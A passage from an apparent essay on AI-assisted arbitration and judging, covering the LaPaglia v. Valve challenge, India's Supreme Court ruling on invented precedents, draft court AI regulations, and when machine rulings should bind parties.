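John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an antitrust arbitration against Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in San Diego to annul the award, arguing that the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, had exceeded his powers by letting AI decide. LaPaglia alleged that Saydah had told the parties that he used AI to write articles and that he wanted to rule quickly because of a trip to the Galapagos, according to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025).

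LaPaglia also relied on the award's text, which contained statements that nobody had made in the case, for instance that Roblox, a children's games platform, had succeeded with horror content. A law clerk pasted that paragraph into ChatGPT, which classified it as probably written by AI. Valve answered that this was one paragraph of a 27-page award, that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for inventing citations with AI, and that the petition itself misquoted an 1853 case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) traces the quotation to notes printed after the case in an old law report.

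The court dismissed LaPaglia's petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without reaching the question. A federal court can hear a case only if it arises under federal law or if it is between citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The underlying dispute involved antitrust, which is federal law, but under the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Badgerow v. Walters*, a court asked to annul an award may not rely on the underlying dispute to establish jurisdiction under federal law. LaPaglia's claim was also worth too little to meet the $75,000 requirement.

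The challenger could have tried a state court, though California normally allows only 100 days to contest an award. His evidence was weaker than in the Quebec case, where it was easy to check that five sources were missing. People also invent irrelevant facts, and ChatGPT can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a paragraph. The dismissal still matters because AI arbitration is cheapest and most attractive for small claims, most of which fall below the federal threshold.

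### India's stricter test

India's Supreme Court has gone further than Quebec, though in a case about a state tribunal rather than a private arbitrator. A bank had asked the National Company Law Tribunal to open insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. The tribunal agreed in August 2024, citing six precedents. Three had citations that did not exist, and the other three were real judgments quoted with paragraphs the judges never wrote. The bank said its lawyers had not supplied the precedents. The appeal tribunal repeated the list without noticing the fakes, which were discovered only when the case reached the Supreme Court.

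On 2 July 2026, the Supreme Court of India set aside both rulings in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). The judges held that a decision must be set aside if it contains even "an iota" of invented material, whether or not that material affected the result. Earlier in the year, they had dealt with a property case in which a trial court relied on false AI-generated rulings. Telangana Today (2026) reports that the judges' concern in that case was the process, not the merits.

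| | Quebec | India |
|---|---|---|
| Who relied on invented sources | A private arbitrator | A state tribunal |
| Does the effect on the result matter? | Yes | No |
| What happened next | New arbitrator within 60 days | Same tribunal, preferably within two weeks |

The Indian test is easier to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources. But a debtor who owes the money could use it to overturn a correct ruling over one false footnote and delay payment by two years. The strict test is still reasonable for rulings that software drafts, because a program can look up every citation and compare each quotation with the original before the ruling is issued. A country that adopts the Indian test should also copy the two-week target.

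### Must an arbitrator be human?

French, Dutch and Spanish law require an arbitrator to be a natural person, although the French rule appears among the provisions on domestic arbitration. A French court could annul an award if AI effectively took the arbitrator's place, according to Mayer Brown. Most arbitration laws, including those based on the Model Law, don't address whether an arbitrator must be human, because their drafters in the twentieth century had no need to.

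Arbitral bodies have filled some of the gap with guidelines. Those of the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center and the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, tell arbitrators not to hand their decisions to AI. Such guidelines bind the parties only if they adopt them, though a court may use them as evidence of what the parties expected. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* observes that they also leave open where assistance ends and deciding begins. It cites a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case in which 77% of respondents were comfortable with AI calculating damages, costs and interest, and 66% supported its use to summarise submissions. Summarising submissions is much closer to judging than calculating damages is, because a summary can settle a case, as the flood loan showed.

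The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), which was open for comment until 15 July, would let courts use AI for transcription, translation, legal research and summaries. It would forbid any judgment reached by software alone, and any use of AI to score the credibility of parties or witnesses. Judges could not excuse a wrong decision by blaming information the AI made up. Courts would also have to actively look for ways to use AI, and anyone who refused a tool would have to give written reasons.

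The draft rules require officials to take reasonable care to verify a model's output before using it, but the responsible officer may skip the check if he or she records why. In a court with thousands of pending cases, "lack of time" could become the standard reason. The rules would cover courts, tribunals and statutory commissions, but not the private loan platforms, where an arbitrator can freeze a borrower's accounts. *Beyond the Courtroom* advises against copying the draft wholesale into arbitration, since lawyers, arbitrators and institutions use AI for different purposes. It also notes that arbitration is confidential, so misuse there may never come to light.

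The California bill against delegating arbitrators' decisions to generative AI might conflict with federal law. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down state rules that single out arbitration for worse treatment than other contracts, so the bill might fail if the Federal Arbitration Act protects machine rulings. If Horton is right that the Act covers only human arbitrators, a state could ban fully automated rulings, but its legal case for regulating how human arbitrators work would be weaker.

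### Binding as a contract

There is a good argument that none of this should matter when both sides knowingly chose a machine. People can agree to let an index set their rent, a surveyor value their house or a coin decide who pays for dinner. On this view, if two traders agree that a named model will settle disputes of up to 200 dollars, a court has no reason to protect them from it. They knew they would not get a human judge, and they may never have been able to afford one.

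The reasoning in the Quebec case partly supports them. Sheehan objected to delegation mainly because the parties had chosen a particular person. That objection does not apply when the parties choose a model. His worries about public confidence and hidden bias remain, but those are reasons to regulate the forum, not necessarily to release the loser from a promise.

Contract law already offers ways to make a ruling binding without arbitration. Under English law, parties can agree that an expert will fix a price or settle a technical point, and courts will normally hold them to the answer unless there was fraud or, where the contract says so, an obvious error. Dutch law has "binding advice", which binds as a contract unless holding a party to it would be unacceptable by standards of reasonableness and fairness. A machine ruling could also bind as a contract, even in a country that requires arbitrators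 to be human.

A ruling that binds only as a contract is much harder to enforce abroad, because the New York Convention covers arbitral awards, not contracts. The winner would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit for breach, in which the loser could raise every defence that contract law allows. This would help the loser, because a court could ask whether a borrower understood the clause and whether its terms were unfair, which it has less room to do with an award.

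The freedom-of-contract argument for enforcing machine rulings is strongest when two traders of similar size choose the forum together. It is weakest when the clause is buried in a long loan agreement, because freedom of contract assumes that each party could have refused. A sensible rule would enforce machine rulings as contracts when both sides chose the system after the dispute arose, or when both regularly use it as claimants. If a lender wrote the clause, the borrower should be able to demand a fresh decision by a person.

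### Where no court will act

Where courts are weak, a borrower may have grounds for annulment but be unable to use them because a hearing is ten years away or the court is three days' travel away. The borrower's only options may then be to refuse to pay, appeal to another private forum, or take their business elsewhere.

Refusing to comply works only if the loser still holds the money. An escrow pays out regardless, and under Indian law a lender can enforce an uncontested award against a bank account. Where the only sanction is exclusion from a group, a trader can keep the 1,000 dollars and lose membership. Dishonest debtors can do the same, and the group can't tell them from the borrower with the receipt unless it knows the facts. If a forum shows members the case file and its reasons, they can keep dealing with someone who was right to refuse. This usefully weakens the forum's sanctions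 when it errs, but the parties lose some privacy.

An appeal to another forum has an effect if whoever holds the money or controls membership will obey the second ruling. A mobile-money company could promise to delay payment for a week and follow the appeal body's decision. Europe's dispute bodies for social media have no such commitment from the platforms, and Meta mostly ignores them. The appeal also needs a different judge, preferably a person but at least a different AI model. Suppose a human appeal costs 60 dollars, refunded if the appellant wins. In a 200-dollar dispute, appealing is then worth the money on average if the chance of winning is above 23%, so the fee would deter someone with a one-in-ten chance but not the borrower with the receipt.

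Competition between forums can make rulings more or less fair, depending on who chooses the forum. William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1979 that private judges would have a strong reason to be fair if both sides had to agree on them, since nobody would accept a judge known to favour the opponent. When the claimant alone chooses, judges have a reason to favour claimants. In domain name disputes, the trademark owner who complains selects the body that hears the case. Michael Geist found in 2001 that complainants won 82% of cases at the World Intellectual Property Organization and 83% at the National Arbitration Forum, but 63% at a smaller rival, eResolution, which closed later that year. The three may have received different kinds of cases, so the win rates alone don't prove bias, but a forum in eResolution's position had a clear reason to favour complainants more.

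The same danger exists for AI forums. A lender that could choose among ten of them could test each with a few hundred old cases and pick the most favourable in an afternoon. Competition protects borrowers only if they also help choose the forum, for example by picking one of three that the lender must offer. Most borrowers would still need a consumer group to tell them which forum is fairest.

Leaving a platform is costly for a seller who can't take their reputation along. For example, a seller might earn 600 dollars a month on one marketplace, but on a rival site only 200 a month for the first six months, while building up new ratings, and 500 a month after that. If the trade is expected to last 49 months, leaving would cost the seller 2,400 dollars in the first six months and 4,300 in the rest, or about 137 dollars a month. The marketplace could therefore take up to 137 dollars a month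 from the seller through wrong rulings before the seller would do better by leaving. If the seller could carry the ratings to the new site, that figure would fall to 100.

A courier in a town with one delivery app may have no rival to switch to. A large platform also loses almost nothing when one seller leaves, so threatening to leave has little force unless many people do it together. In October 2011, thousands of small merchants protested against new fees on Taobao's upmarket shopping site by flooding its largest sellers with orders and then demanding refunds. Alibaba softened and postponed the changes within days. Wrong rulings are harder to protest collectively because, unlike the fee increase, they affect one person at a time, and others usually never hear of them.
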